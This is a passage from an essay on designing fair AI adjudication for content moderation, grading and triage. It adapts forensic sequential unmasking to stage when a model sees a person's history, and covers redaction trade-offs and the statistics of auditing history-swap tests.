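3. A second fresh session decides again, and the institution logs any change together with the item that caused it.
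4. The person sees the history that the system used and can contest it, before the decision takes effect if possible.

The institution should withhold the first verdict from the second session, since models tend to anchor on earlier ones. The forensic version can't do this, because a human examiner who sees the suspect's print still remembers the first analysis. With software, the two sessions differ only in the added history, so comparing them shows its effect. The institution should run each stage several times, because a model's estimate can change without any new information.

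Sequential unmasking's limits on later changes are also worth copying. For example, a platform might let history alter a verdict only if the first estimate put the chance of a violation between 30% and 70%. History shouldn't matter much outside that range anyway, but the limit protects people from a model that gives their record too much weight.

The institution can keep everything else it is allowed to store. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a memory system that keeps a full archive but passes only selected facts to the model answering a question. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the system answered 93.6% of questions about changed facts correctly, compared with 60.3% when outdated facts were left in the model's input. A language model selects the facts, which is sensible for an assistant. In an adjudicating system, that model would read the whole history and could pass on the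 most damaging parts. A fixed database query, such as one for all threats against the same person in the past year, is safer because the institution can publish the query and nobody's reputation affects the result.

Appeals need the same separation. Dror describes an April 2024 ruling in which an Oregon court excluded testimony that a second firearms examiner had confirmed the first examiner's findings, because the second examiner had known those findings before starting.

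### One post through the stages

Suppose someone posts, "My landlord is going to get what's coming to him on Friday," and a neighbour reports it as a threat. The platform bans credible threats, and its list lets the system consider earlier threats against the same person. The account has three strikes from the past year, two for spam and one from August for threatening this landlord. A stored profile also describes the author as angry and impulsive.

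The first session reads the post, the replies and the rule. It estimates a 40% chance that the post is a credible threat, so the post would stay up. The software then retrieves the August post, with its date and full text, but not the spam strikes or the profile. The second session estimates 65%, which is enough for removal. The log shows that the August post changed the outcome.

Because the possible harm is serious, the platform hides the new post while it asks the author for a reply. It includes the August post in its notice and explains that this earlier post affected the decision. The author replies that the words in the August post were quoted from the landlord's text message, and that Friday is the date of their housing tribunal hearing. A moderator opens the August post, finds the screenshot of the message and cancels the strike. The system then reassesses the new post with the author's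 explanation and without the strike, and estimates 10%, so the platform restores the post.

If the platform had shown the model the whole account at once, the author would probably never have learned that the August strike mattered, and the strike would have stayed on the record.

If the author had given no good answer, the post would have been removed. The system choosing the sanction would then have received the spam strikes too, assuming the platform's rules count them, but it still wouldn't have needed the profile.

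This procedure requires at least one extra run of the model, which takes little compute, and a delay while the author replies, which may be a bigger problem. A patient with chest pain can't wait, so in triage the system would have to act on a listed fact immediately and let the patient or nurse correct it afterwards.

### What redaction misses and what it removes

The first stage isn't blind if the case file reveals the history, as it often does. A post may mention the author's mosque, and an essay may describe growing up in Lagos. Writing style is even harder to remove. In the study that rewrote correct answers in casual or non-native English, models gave the essays lower marks even though the answers contained no names and the instructions said not to penalise style.

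Dror discusses the same problem in autopsies, where a pathologist can't avoid seeing the race of the person who died. The pathologist can ask a colleague who doesn't know the person's race to examine the X-rays and judge whether the injuries fit a fall. Dror also suggests assessing a witness's credibility from a written transcript instead of a video. An adjudicating system can divide a case in the same way. In a building dispute, one session could compare the photographs of a roof with the contract's specifications without reading the letters in which the parties describe themselves. This doesn't work when the disputed question is about the letters.

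Redaction can also remove information the decision depends on. Replacing "she" with "they" hides a person's gender, but in a dispute between one woman and two men it may also hide who did what. Nobody can assess a complaint of racial discrimination if race has been redacted. In triage, deleting a patient's sex could hide that the patient might be pregnant. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness sometimes requires knowing a fact rather than being blind to it.

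An institution can check for such losses by having a person read the original file and the redacted one and answer the same factual questions about each, such as who signed the contract, when the work stopped and who was present. If the answers differ, the redaction has changed the case. The institution should also keep both versions so that someone who appeals can point out what is missing.

Finally, an institution that deletes all information about people's identities can't find out whether its blind decisions are fair. Suppose a grading system isn't given students' first languages but takes two points off essays with non-native phrasing. The school can detect the pattern only if someone knows which students are non-native speakers. It could store that information separately, linked to the marks by a code, and give access to auditors but not to the grading system or the teachers who approve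 its marks. Storing it still puts privacy at risk, so auditors should collect only what they need for the comparison.

### How many swaps are enough

Suppose auditors take 300 cases, change only an irrelevant part of each person's history, and find that no decision changes. They haven't shown that such changes never happen. Let p be the share of all cases in which a swap would change the decision. The probability of seeing no change in 300 independent cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

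p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

So the auditors can say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. A platform that makes a million decisions a year could still make nearly 10,000 that depend on irrelevant history. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the auditors would need about 3,000 cases without a change.

The cases have to be independent. Thirty posts tested under ten different names also make 300 pairs, but if the model treats every version of a post alike, they provide little more information than 30 independent pairs, for which the bound is about 9.5%.

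The choice of cases also matters, because history mostly affects decisions that are already close. Suppose one case in ten is borderline, and irrelevant history changes the decision in 8% of borderline cases and in no others. The overall rate is then 0.8%, and a random sample of 300 cases has about a 9% chance of containing no changed decisions. A sample of 300 borderline cases would contain about 24. Auditors should therefore test borderline cases separately and report their rate alongside the overall rate.

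Auditors are unlikely to find zero changed verdicts, since models' verdicts also vary between identical runs. Suppose 24 of 300 verdicts change after the auditors swap the history, and 15 change when they run the same cases again. The difference of nine could easily be due to chance, which typically moves such a difference by about six. With 3,000 cases and the same rates, the counts would be 240 and 150. Chance would typically move that difference of 90 by only about 20, so the auditors could be confident that the history had an effect.

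They should make each swap in a test copy of the institution's database, before any software retrieves or redacts the history. Editing the final prompt would test only the model and would miss a name left in the title of an uploaded file, or a profile that the human reviewer can still open.
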